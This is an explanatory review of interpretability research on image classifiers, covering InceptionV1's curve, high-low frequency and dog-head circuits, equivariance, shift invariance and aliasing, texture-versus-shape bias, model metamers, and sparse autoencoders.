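The hand-written version is the most demanding test, because someone who had misunderstood the circuit would probably build one that did not work. It uses about 50,000 weights. According to *Curve Circuits* (2021), the artificial units approximate the natural ones on synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations. The group had therefore understood how the network detects the shape of a curve, but the artificial units lack the natural ones' tolerance of changes in colour and texture.

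Part of the answer could lie in the many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues say they cannot explain, since small weights may matter when there are enough of them. Suppose a unit receives 5×5 grids from 256 channels, which gives it 6,400 weights. Ten weights of 0.5 form the arc, and the other 6,390 have a size of 0.01 and random signs. If every input is 1, the arc contributes 5 and the small weights typically contribute about 0.8 in either direction. But if an image activated only the inputs with positive small weights, those weights would contribute about 32. Natural images may never come close to this, but a person can't tell whether they do from the large weights.

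It is also unclear why curve detectors in several models respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Proposed explanations include the spokes of wheels and the marks around clock faces, but none is clearly better than the others.

Single units may also not be the right pieces for describing this circuit. The ten units leave gaps between their preferred orientations, and other units fill some of these gaps by responding to curves in two orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) analyzed InceptionV1 again, using learned features instead of units. An ordinary sparse autoencoder filled most of the gaps but used a separate feature for each narrow range of orientations. A version that allows multidimensional features covered all orientations with a single feature.

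The dimensions of this feature correspond to waves of different frequencies around the circle of orientations. A response that varies as cos θ repeats after a full turn, and one that varies as cos 2θ repeats after half a turn. *Structuring Sparsity* uses the cos 2θ response to explain why some families of curve-detecting units repeat every 180 degrees. If this is right, the ten curve detectors are samples from something continuous, and treating each as a separate feature with its own direction obscures how they are related.

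### High-low frequency detectors

Most people would guess that an image classifier has curve detectors. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1's early layers are less obvious, and even the researchers who found them were confused at first. These units respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth, slowly varying patterns on the other. They probably help to find the edges of objects, because a camera focused on a dog leaves the grass behind it blurred. (Researchers later reported a parallel in the visual cortex of mice.)

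In the layer below the high-low frequency detectors, one combination of units responds to fine patterns and another to smooth ones, whatever their orientation. Each detector has positive weights from the first combination on one side of its grid of weights and from the second on the other side. Detectors for other orientations have the same pattern, rotated.

Olah and colleagues say that all seven tests can also be applied to this feature with small changes, such as drawing synthetic images with one finely patterned half and one smooth half. People can easily see curves in a picture of a unit if they expect to find them. Nobody was looking for this feature, so expectation is less likely to explain why the researchers saw it.

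### Dog heads facing left and right

A circuit for dog heads spans four layers and is closer to the objects the network has to classify. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs. Over three layers, some of these units form two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for those facing right. At each step, units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Units in the circuit's last layer combine the two pathways and respond to dog heads facing either way.

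A much simpler network could have added up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout without regard to where they are. A small calculation shows the difference. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place. If the pathways inhibit each other with a weight of −1, the joined unit computes

ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

The result is 1 for a clear left-facing head (l = 1, r = 0) and for a clear right-facing head (l = 0, r = 1). If both kinds of evidence are equally strong, as might happen with a jumble of dog parts, the result is 0. A unit that only added l and r would give 2 when both are 1, so it would respond more strongly to the jumble than to a real head. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

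The grids also show where the parts have to be. Some units respond to a head together with a neck, and their weights from head units are positive only on the side where the head belongs. In the last step, the positive weights for the two directions extend from the centre to opposite sides, so snouts facing either way can line up at the same point.

This is evidence against the view that units for objects respond only to texture, since a texture detector would not need separate pathways for left and right. It is less certain how much the final response depends on these pathways because, according to the essay, parts of the head also influence the later units directly. If these direct connections were strong, scrambled dog parts could still activate the units. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights, and they argue that anyone who understands a circuit should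 be able to predict the effect of such edits.

This kind of reading becomes harder where a layer spreads one feature over many units, as happens with the car feature.

### Rotated features and rotated weights

The high-low frequency and curve circuits each contain rotated copies of a single pattern. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that this symmetry is widespread in InceptionV1. Convolution repeats a feature at every position but not at different angles, so training must have produced the rotated copies separately.

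This is a form of equivariance, because rotating the image has about the same effect as reassigning activity among the units of the family. If a curve turns by 36 degrees, the activity moves to the detector that prefers the new angle. The match is approximate because there are gaps between the angles the detectors prefer.

The symmetry also appears in the connections. Let T be a rotation that turns an earlier feature a into T(a) and a later feature b into T(b). Then approximately

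W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

with the grid itself rotated by the same angle. The strength and sign of a connection therefore depend on the relative angle between two features. With ten orientations in each layer, there are 100 grids between the two families but only ten relative angles. A researcher who understands ten grids can predict the others, which greatly reduces the work.

The circuits above show three ways that feature families connect. The high-low frequency circuit builds oriented features from unoriented ones. The final step in the dog-head circuit does the reverse, combining mirrored features into one that responds to either direction. In the curve circuit, the features in both layers are oriented. Among four early and four full curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, each early detector excites the full detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite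 orientation.

Similar patterns occur for changes in colour, reflection and size. In early layers, families of units respond to the same arrangement in different colours. In later layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs more common, probably because dogs in photographs often face left or right but are rarely upside down. Small curve detectors feed a small circle detector in an early layer, and larger curve detectors feed a larger circle detector in a later one.

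*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) tested part of this explanation on a circle detector. It removed connections while trying to preserve the unit's response to a chosen set of images, then compared the remaining connections for different sets. The detector used separate sets of weights for arcs at different rotations, as expected if it combines differently oriented curve detectors, and the same set for arcs with the same rotation but different sizes. This is useful support because an automatic procedure picked the weights, so the result depended less on a person's idea of a tidy circuit.

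Selective choice of examples is a bigger concern in the work on natural equivariance. Olah and colleagues state that they chose the four curve detectors and the colour units to make the circuits as simple as possible. Other colour units respond to a range of hues and have more complicated connections. Simple examples help explain a pattern, but they can't show what share of the network's weights follow it.

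They also trained a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the units had to have 16 rotated copies and the rest had to ignore rotation. It developed counterparts to many of InceptionV1's rotated families, including curve detectors and detectors for the way fur parts. Because the architecture required the rotated copies, the only evidence is that the copied features were of familiar kinds. However, the researchers had not tuned this network, and its accuracy was very poor.

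### The same features in other networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in the classifiers AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, a residual network. They also found some low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects, and in simple convolutional networks they trained from scratch.

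They describe this evidence as anecdotal, which is accurate because they had not compared the models systematically. The examples are also early features, and in early layers all these networks have small receptive fields and process similar photographs. Later features could be much less consistent across networks. Two units in different networks may respond to nearly the same images but detect different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies.

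They suggest a stricter test that would first establish that particular features, not just correlated ones, form in many models, and then follow those features through several layers to check that the weights between them have the same structure. The pictures from the four classifiers address only the first part. They show that curve detectors recur, but not that each network builds them from arcs of positive weights and inhibits opposite orientations.

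More recently, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested features in vision transformers on synthetic curves of many angles and curvatures, much as earlier researchers had tested units in InceptionV1, and found some that act as curve detectors. Since transformers lack the built-in locality of convolution, this makes it more likely that networks learn curve detectors because curves are useful for recognising natural images. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) extends this line of work from rotation to size and from InceptionV1 to a residual network.

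### Finding circuits automatically

The group that studied the ten curve detectors expected the work to take a week, but it took months, too slow a pace to analyze the whole network by hand.

Automated methods start from a set of examples of a concept or behaviour and search for the part of the network responsible for it. ACDC, published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, removes connections one at a time and uses activation patching to check whether the behaviour survives. It rediscovered circuits in transformers that had already been found by hand. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues applied this approach to vision models, tracing a concept through the connections between units. In *EXP-CAM* (2025), Suhail, Anand and Sethi credit this work with showing that targeted edits to the circuits could change a model's predictions and make it more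 robust. Such edits are stronger evidence than a diagram because they show that the selected parts affect the output.

Suhail and colleagues look for the circuit behind a single prediction. They first train a small network to hide as much of the picture as possible while keeping the classifier's answer and internal activations about the same. In one photograph of a dog, the classifier, ResNet-18, kept its answer with about 5% of the pixels, and its confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. They then run the reduced picture through the classifier and keep the most active channels in each layer. To score the connection between two channels, they add up the absolute values of the weights in the grid connecting them and multiply the sum by the earlier channel's activity.

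This score is quick to compute, but it discards the signs and positions of the weights, which made the curve circuit readable. An arc of weights of 1 gets the same score as an arc of weights of −1, so the score doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition. Moving the weights to other positions in the grid wouldn't change the score either. The resulting graph can help researchers decide where to look, but it can't distinguish a curve circuit from one that inhibits curves.

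Automated methods can also separate the roles of one unit. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* studied a unit that responded to both terriers and metal cylinders. Pruning to preserve the terrier response kept different weights than pruning to preserve the metal response. When each half of the images was a random mix of dogs and metal, the two sets of weights were nearly the same. People may therefore be able to interpret a polysemantic unit's incoming connections if they first separate the images that activate it. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) also aims for finer divisions, with circuits for individual concepts.

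All of these results depend on the chosen examples. If most photographs of crocodiles also contain water, the circuit may include units for water. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report that swapping a few examples for others of the same kind can change a circuit considerably. They therefore run an existing method many times on random subsets of the examples and include a unit in the final circuit only if it appears in a large enough share of the runs. They exclude units that almost never appear and leave the rest undecided.

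They can then prove how many examples someone could add, remove or replace without changing any of the decisions that were made. If each run drops every example with probability p, and a decision requires a share of more than τ of the runs, this number is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the result is 5. So if 95% agreement holds when each run sees only about a tenth of the photographs, then no five changes to the collection can alter the decision. The proof holds with a chosen level of confidence, because the shares come from a limited number of runs.

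In the crocodile example, the procedure kept a unit for teeth and left out one for birds. Across tests with two ResNets and a vision transformer, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unusual kinds of images than the circuits from the original methods, and used up to 41% fewer units. Typical gains would be smaller.

Stability is useful, but a method that always picked the same wrong units would also be stable. The accuracy tests on unusual images partly guard against this. For vision models, Anani and colleagues select individual units by measures such as average activation, so their circuits are lists of units that matter for a concept. Someone would still have to read the grids between a tooth unit and a crocodile unit to learn how the network gets from one to the other.

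## Testing invariance to shifts, viewpoint and texture

A unit's incoming weights show which earlier features it combines, but it is hard to tell from them which changes to an image would leave its response the same. The hierarchical account assumes that higher layers discard variation in pose, lighting and background. Researchers can test this by changing one property of an image and measuring the effect on the network's activations or answer.

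### Invariance and equivariance

Let T be a transformation of the image, such as a shift by one pixel, and let f be the function a network computes up to some layer. The layer is invariant to T if, for every image x,

f(Tx) = f(x)

It is equivariant if some fixed transformation T′ of its activations satisfies

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

For a shift, T′ would shift every feature map by a matching amount. Invariance is the special case in which T′ changes nothing. We would want the final class scores to be invariant, but a layer of edge detectors to be equivariant, because later layers use the positions of the edges.

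In one dimension, a convolution with weights w computes y[n] = Σₖ w[k] x[n + k]. If the input moves by one position, so that x′[n] = x[n − 1], the output becomes

y′[n] = Σₖ w[k] x[n − 1 + k] = y[n − 1]

This is the old output shifted by one position. The step works because the weights do not depend on n. A ReLU preserves the property because it applies the same function at every position.

Summing a whole feature map then gives a number that is invariant to shifts, because a shift only rearranges the terms of the sum. Azulay and Weiss (2018) point out in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a network built only from such layers would be invariant to whole-pixel shifts of any image, even an unfamiliar one, apart from effects at the borders.

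### Strides and aliasing

Most convolutional networks also skip positions to save computation. The distance between the positions a layer keeps is its stride, and a stride above one breaks equivariance. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows this with the signal 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1. Max-pooling in pairs keeps the larger value of each pair and gives 0,1,0,1. Shifting the signal one position to the left and moving the first value to the end gives 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0. Every pair now contains a 1, so max-pooling gives 1,1,1,1.

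Zhang divides pooling into two steps to find the cause. The first step is equivariant. It takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1. The second step keeps every other value. Starting from the first value gives 0,1,0,1 and starting from the second gives 1,1,1,1, so shifting the input by one position switches the output from one to the other.

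The general problem is aliasing. Regular samples can capture a repeating pattern only if there are more than two samples per cycle. A finer pattern shows up in the samples as a coarser one. For example, ten samples across nine evenly spaced stripes look the same as ten samples of a single broad stripe. If the nine stripes move slightly to the right, the broad stripe moves to the left, nine times as far. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films.

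The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. Zhang puts a blur between the two steps of pooling. In the example, replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75 four times for the shifted one. The two outputs are closer to each other than they were without the blur, and both add up to 3 instead of 2 and 4.

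Even without blurring, a layer with a stride of two is equivariant to shifts by an even number of pixels. Each further halving of the resolution doubles the required step, so after five pooling layers equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss report a combined stride of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, another image classifier, so exact invariance holds for only one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts.

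### One-pixel shifts in trained networks

Azulay and Weiss measured how much this matters in practice, using six pretrained convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. In one test they cropped a photograph and moved the crop window by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. For the three networks from one software library, the top-ranked answer changed for 6 to 7% of images in the first test and 18 to 20% in the second. The highest rates in any test were close to 30%. People could not see the difference between the two images, and the researchers had not searched for a shift that would change the answer, as is done to create adversarial examples.

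They also trained classifiers on intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones. The hierarchical account implies that deeper layers should be less sensitive to such shifts.

Training on randomly placed crops did not fully make up for the architecture, because the loss rewards invariance only on the training images, and those are not very varied. For example, nearly all the ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the dog's face. The networks learned to ignore shifts mainly in images similar to those in the training set. Azulay and Weiss scored each test image by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in that set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical images, but it did in nearly 30% of cases for the least typical.

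Zhang's blurring helped only a little on ImageNet. With it, the share of images that a ResNet-50 classified the same way after two different shifts rose by up to 2.1 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this change, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted class for about 15% of photographs shrunk to an unfamiliar size.

They attribute the remaining errors to the non-linear steps after the blur, which can create new fine detail. In their example, a single spike gives 0,4,4,0 after blurring and sampling, and the same spike shifted by one position gives 1,6,1,0. Both add up to 8, but after a non-linearity sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals are 0 and 6.

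*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead uses adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which chooses the positions to keep based on the signal rather than always keeping the same ones. This gives exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts without blurring.

### Equivariance in transformers

All of these experiments used convolutional networks, mostly designs from the 2010s. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared 410 image classifiers, including vision transformers. Their measure covers shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Let Tₜ shift an image by t pixels and T′ₜ be the matching change in the output. The Lie derivative is

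ℒf(x) = d/dt [T′₋ₜ f(Tₜx)] at t = 0

The Lie derivative ℒf(x) measures how fast the result changes when we shift the input slightly and then undo the shift in the output. For class scores, there is no shift to undo. The derivative is zero if f is equivariant. Gruver and colleagues average ‖ℒf(x)‖² over many images and divide by the number of outputs to get the local equivariance error.

Tests that shift an image by whole pixels can miss errors that this measure finds. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is 0.8 + 0.05 sin(2πt), where t is the shift in pixels. The score is 0.8 at every whole-pixel shift, so such a test would find perfect invariance. But the derivative at t = 0 is 0.05 × 2π, or about 0.31 per pixel.

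The measure can also be divided among layers. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

ℒ(f∘h)(x) = (ℒf)(h(x)) + J·(ℒh)(x)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. Each layer adds its own error, and later layers amplify or shrink it. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and non-linearities. In vision transformers, the largest source was the first step, which cuts the image into patches and so amounts to a convolution with a stride of a whole patch.

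More accurate models had smaller equivariance errors. Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference in this error between convolutional networks and transformers of the same accuracy, although only convolutional networks have shift equivariance built into their layers. Larger models, more data and better training recipes each reduced the error more than adding Zhang's blur to a ResNet-50 did. These are comparisons between existing models, so they do not show that equivariance causes higher accuracy. The error also grew for both architectures on images unlike the training data, such as medical scans, which agrees with what Azulay and Weiss found for atypical photographs.

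More recent work has not settled which architecture is more stable. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) cite earlier studies in stating that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. Gruver and colleagues held accuracy constant, which may account for some of the disagreement.

Michaeli and Soudry's own experiments concern how to remove the sensitivity. Besides the cutting into patches, they list the position vectors, the class token, the separate normalisation of each token and the non-linearities as sources of error. Ordinary attention is a problem too, so they start from XCiT, a vision transformer whose attention compares channels instead of tokens. Each comparison is a sum over all positions, so a shift leaves it unchanged, and using it to mix equivariant channels gives equivariant channels again. They replaced or removed the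 other sources of error and tested the result with random shifts in which pixels leaving one edge return at the other:

| Version of XCiT-Small | ImageNet accuracy | Same answer after whole-pixel shift | Same answer after half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| With APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The standard version's answer still changed for about one image in twelve. If an adversary could choose the worst whole-pixel shift for each image, the standard version's accuracy fell to 70.9%, compared with 81.3% for the alias-free version. The alias-free version needs more computation, but it shows that a transformer can be almost invariant to these shifts with hardly any loss of accuracy.

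### Size, rotation and viewpoint

Azulay and Weiss found that enlarging an embedded photograph by one pixel could also change the network's answer. Gruver and colleagues found the same relation between accuracy and equivariance for rotation and shearing as for shifts. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. It had an error rate of 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for architectures with rotation built in. So a transformer can learn this symmetry from data that fully cover it. Designers still build the symmetry in when they want to guarantee it, as in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026), which covers rotations and mirror reflections.

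A change of viewpoint is harder to test because no transformation of the pixels produces it. When a dog turns its head, one ear disappears and the other comes into view, so the new image contains information that the old one lacked. Instead of checking whether f(Tx) = f(x), the test therefore has to compare f across several pictures of the same object, taken from a video or rendered from a 3D model. Azulay and Weiss show a video of an otter in which a barely visible change of posture makes the score for the correct class drop abruptly, but we can't tell from a single chosen example how common such drops are.

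InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which suggests that networks can become tolerant of viewpoint by detecting each view separately and then combining them. An invariance built this way would probably cover only the views that are common in the training photographs.

### Texture against shape

If later layers detect objects as arrangements of parts, they should depend on shape more than on surface texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which the two disagree. They used style transfer, an optimisation method that gives one picture the texture statistics of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the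 shape or the texture, these shares matched the shape:

| Observer | Shape answers |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The architecture does not force this result. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave 81% shape answers. Classifying ordinary ImageNet pictures apparently does not require much use of shape. A modified ResNet-50 whose units could each depend on only 9×9 pixels had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. On the repainted pictures, the modified version scored 10.0% and the normal version 79.0%.

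*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to the design of this experiment. The transferred textures also contain colour and pieces of outline. They cover the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class an advantage in a network that collects evidence from the whole image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

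Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and see how much accuracy remains. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and for local shape they used a 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. For texture they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and for colour they converted the picture to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures:

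| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, came closest to the human results. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Training also matters a great deal, since the two ResNet-50s have the same architecture.

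The study with conflicting cues tests which cue a network follows, while the study that weakens cues tests whether the network can do without them. A classifier that can recognize a dog by either its outline or its fur would still work after losing one of them, regardless of which it follows when they conflict. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by weakening two cues at once, and accuracy was highest when only shape remained.

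The two studies also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. The 2025 study would count much of the information in such a picture as local shape. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that recognises small patterns and relies less than people do on how they fit together.

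But the claim that texture is unimportant seems too strong. With smoothing, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter also left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so the drops of 20% and 72% are not directly comparable. Most of the test pictures were also ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

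Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also asked people to name either the shape or the texture in the 2018 images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. The 95.9% for humans may therefore be partly due to textures that people could not recognise.

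Kim and colleagues made a set of images that shows shape and texture separately, and scored each by how high the correct class ranked among all of a network's classes. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average. This shows that the networks can use both cues, but not which one they would prefer for the same object, because the shapes and textures come from different categories, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture.

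### Images that only the network recognises

All the tests so far vary something that a person thought of, but a network may also ignore differences that nobody would think to test. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences using model metamers, which are images that differ physically but produce nearly the same activations at some stage of a network.

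Researchers first record the activations a(x) that a photograph x produces at the chosen stage. Starting from random noise z, they change the pixels by gradient descent to reduce the difference between a(z) and a(x). This matches all the activations at that stage, whereas feature visualisation maximises one. In a feedforward network, a match at one stage carries through to every later stage, including the final answer. Activations at earlier stages can still differ, because the network may discard the difference by the time it reaches the chosen stage.

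If a network discarded only what people discard, people should recognise the metamer of a dog as a dog. Feather and colleagues tested this with metamers from ten vision models, asking people to assign each one to one of 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell with depth and was near chance at the last stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified them the same way as the original photographs, and the activations for the two usually had correlations close to 1.

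Self-supervised models gave similar results, so the problem is not specific to training with labels. Two networks trained on the repainted images of Geirhos and colleagues had metamers just as hard to recognise, which suggests that texture bias does not explain the problem either. Reducing aliasing in AlexNet made metamers from the middle stages much easier to recognise but had little effect at the end of the network. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images altered to make it misclassify them, helped at late stages too, though people still recognised those metamers less well than natural images.

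Metamers made for one network were usually also unrecognisable to other networks. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network rather than required by the task. This is a problem for universality, because features in two networks could respond to the same photographs but ignore different changes to them.

The test can reveal invariances that a network has and people lack, but not those that people have and the network lacks. A network that copied its input would pass, since its metamers would be identical to the originals. The generated images are also very unlike photographs, so a network could behave sensibly on photographs and still fail. Favouring smooth images in the search made metamers easier to recognise, though still much harder than natural images.

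### Checking a feature's label

A metamer that reproduces all of a late stage's activations must also reproduce the value of every feature defined as a direction in that stage. If a feature labelled "dog face" is active for a photograph, it is about equally active for a metamer of that photograph that looks like noise to a person. The label can still be accurate for photographs, but it does not describe everything that activates the feature.

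The other experiments suggest easy ways to test a feature's label. A researcher can compare the feature's value before and after shifting the picture by a pixel, enlarging it, smoothing its textures or shuffling its pieces. If a supposed dog-face feature stays active when the eyes and snout are in the wrong places, it may detect a collection of small patterns instead of a face. A feature that switches off after a one-pixel shift depends on something its label leaves out. Since networks are less stable on atypical pictures, the test images should include some that do not resemble the feature's top-activating examples.

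Methods that combine positions, such as feature visualisation and Network Dissection, need a similar check. In Zhang's example, the average of the pooled map is 0.5 before the shift and 1 after it, although the pattern is the same. Averaging over the map would therefore make the feature appear twice as strong. Repeating the measurement over several small shifts would reveal this. In a vision transformer with position vectors, the same patch content starts from a different vector at each position, so averaging over tokens can hide a feature that works in only one part of the image.

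Activation patching between a picture and a shifted copy can give misleading results. The two sets of activations correspond exactly only if the shift is a multiple of the layer's combined stride, and even then not near the borders. For other shifts, moving the activations to the matching position can create a combination that the network would never produce from the shifted picture. A change in the output might then come from this mismatch rather than the feature under study.

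## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

Testing a feature's label is of little use if the feature is the wrong thing to label. Researchers have mostly treated single units in convolutional networks as features, and two cases in InceptionV1 show how this can fail. Unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so no single label fits it. InceptionV1 also has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mainly respond to dogs, so none of those units can serve as the car detector.

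Olah and colleagues think the car case helps explain why polysemantic units exist. The network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs one layer later, so a shared computation for detecting cars and dogs doesn't explain the mixed units. They suspect that the mixing saves units for more important tasks.

A feature that doesn't match any single unit may still be a direction in a layer's activation space. Researchers now mostly search for such directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from the layer's activations.

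### More features than units

A unit can be polysemantic even when its layer stores no more features than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units represents cats with the direction (0.8, 0.6) and cars with the direction (0.6, −0.8). The first unit responds to both, but the directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes would give each feature its own unit. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that units in a network with random weights can also be polysemantic.

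In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, as in the earlier example of two units that represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart. If the features are cats, cars and dogs, no rotation can give each of them its own unit. The strengths of the features are also ambiguous, because the three directions add up to zero. A cat alone at strength 2 produces the same activations as a cat at strength 3 with a car and a dog at strength 1 each. The cat alone is the better explanation if only a few features are active at once. This assumption is called sparsity, and without it there would be no way to choose between the two explanations.

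Features interfere less in larger layers because two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n. That is 0.036 for the 768 numbers in each token of a mid-sized vision transformer. If eight features are active at strength 1, they add interference of about √8 × 0.036, or 0.1, to the reading of any other feature. This is easy to distinguish from the reading of about 1 that an active feature would give. With 200 active features, the interference would be about 0.5. A layer can therefore store many thousands of features, but only if few of them are active for any one input.

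### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x, a list of n numbers, and computes a longer list z of m feature strengths. It then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are constant vectors. Each column of the decoder D is the direction of one feature, and the matching row of the encoder E detects it. Training reduces the average of

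‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

over many inputs. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. By itself, it would not lead to useful features. With m = 2n, the autoencoder could use one entry for the positive values of each unit and another for the negative values. The reconstruction would be perfect, and the dictionary would simply contain the original units.

The second term penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the example with three animals and vehicles, the penalty is 2λ for the cat alone and 5λ for the mixture, so training favours the cat alone. Training also has to fix the lengths of the decoder's columns or include them in the penalty. Otherwise, it could double the length of a column and halve the strength of its feature, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

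As a side effect, the penalty shrinks feature strengths and removes weak features. If one feature of true strength a is active and the decoder has the right direction for it, the loss for an estimated strength z is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 2 becomes 1.8, and any strength below 0.2 becomes 0. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. Gated autoencoders compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

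### What dictionary size changes

The studies below use dictionaries with 2 to 64 times as many features as the layer has units. A larger dictionary can contain more specific features, but it may also lose general ones. Suppose a network represents "animal", "dog", "cat" and "horse" with four perpendicular directions of length 1, and a picture of a dog activates both "animal" and "dog" at strength 1. A dictionary with these four directions would reconstruct the activation perfectly using two features, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single direction halfway between "animal" and "dog" would also reconstruct it perfectly, but with one feature at strength √2 and a penalty of only 1.41λ.

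The best three-entry dictionary would therefore have a combined feature for each kind of animal. Adding a fourth entry for "animal" would not lower the loss, although the network has a separate direction for animals. If the dictionary had only one entry and the collection also included pictures without animals, the best feature would be close to "animal". So the general feature would appear in the smallest dictionary and be missing from larger ones.

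A related fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because more specific features cover them instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several faults. Absorption matters especially for work on hierarchies because a level missing from a dictionary may still exist in the network.

### Dictionaries for InceptionV1

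In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. Earlier attempts to classify one unit in the second layer had failed. The autoencoder for that layer split the unit into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and striped patterns. In mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, a unit for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature with the same orientation.

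The dictionary for mixed3b also contained curve detectors. Gorton tested them with synthetic curves, as earlier researchers had tested the units. Some features closely matched known units, and others responded to orientations between those of the known units.

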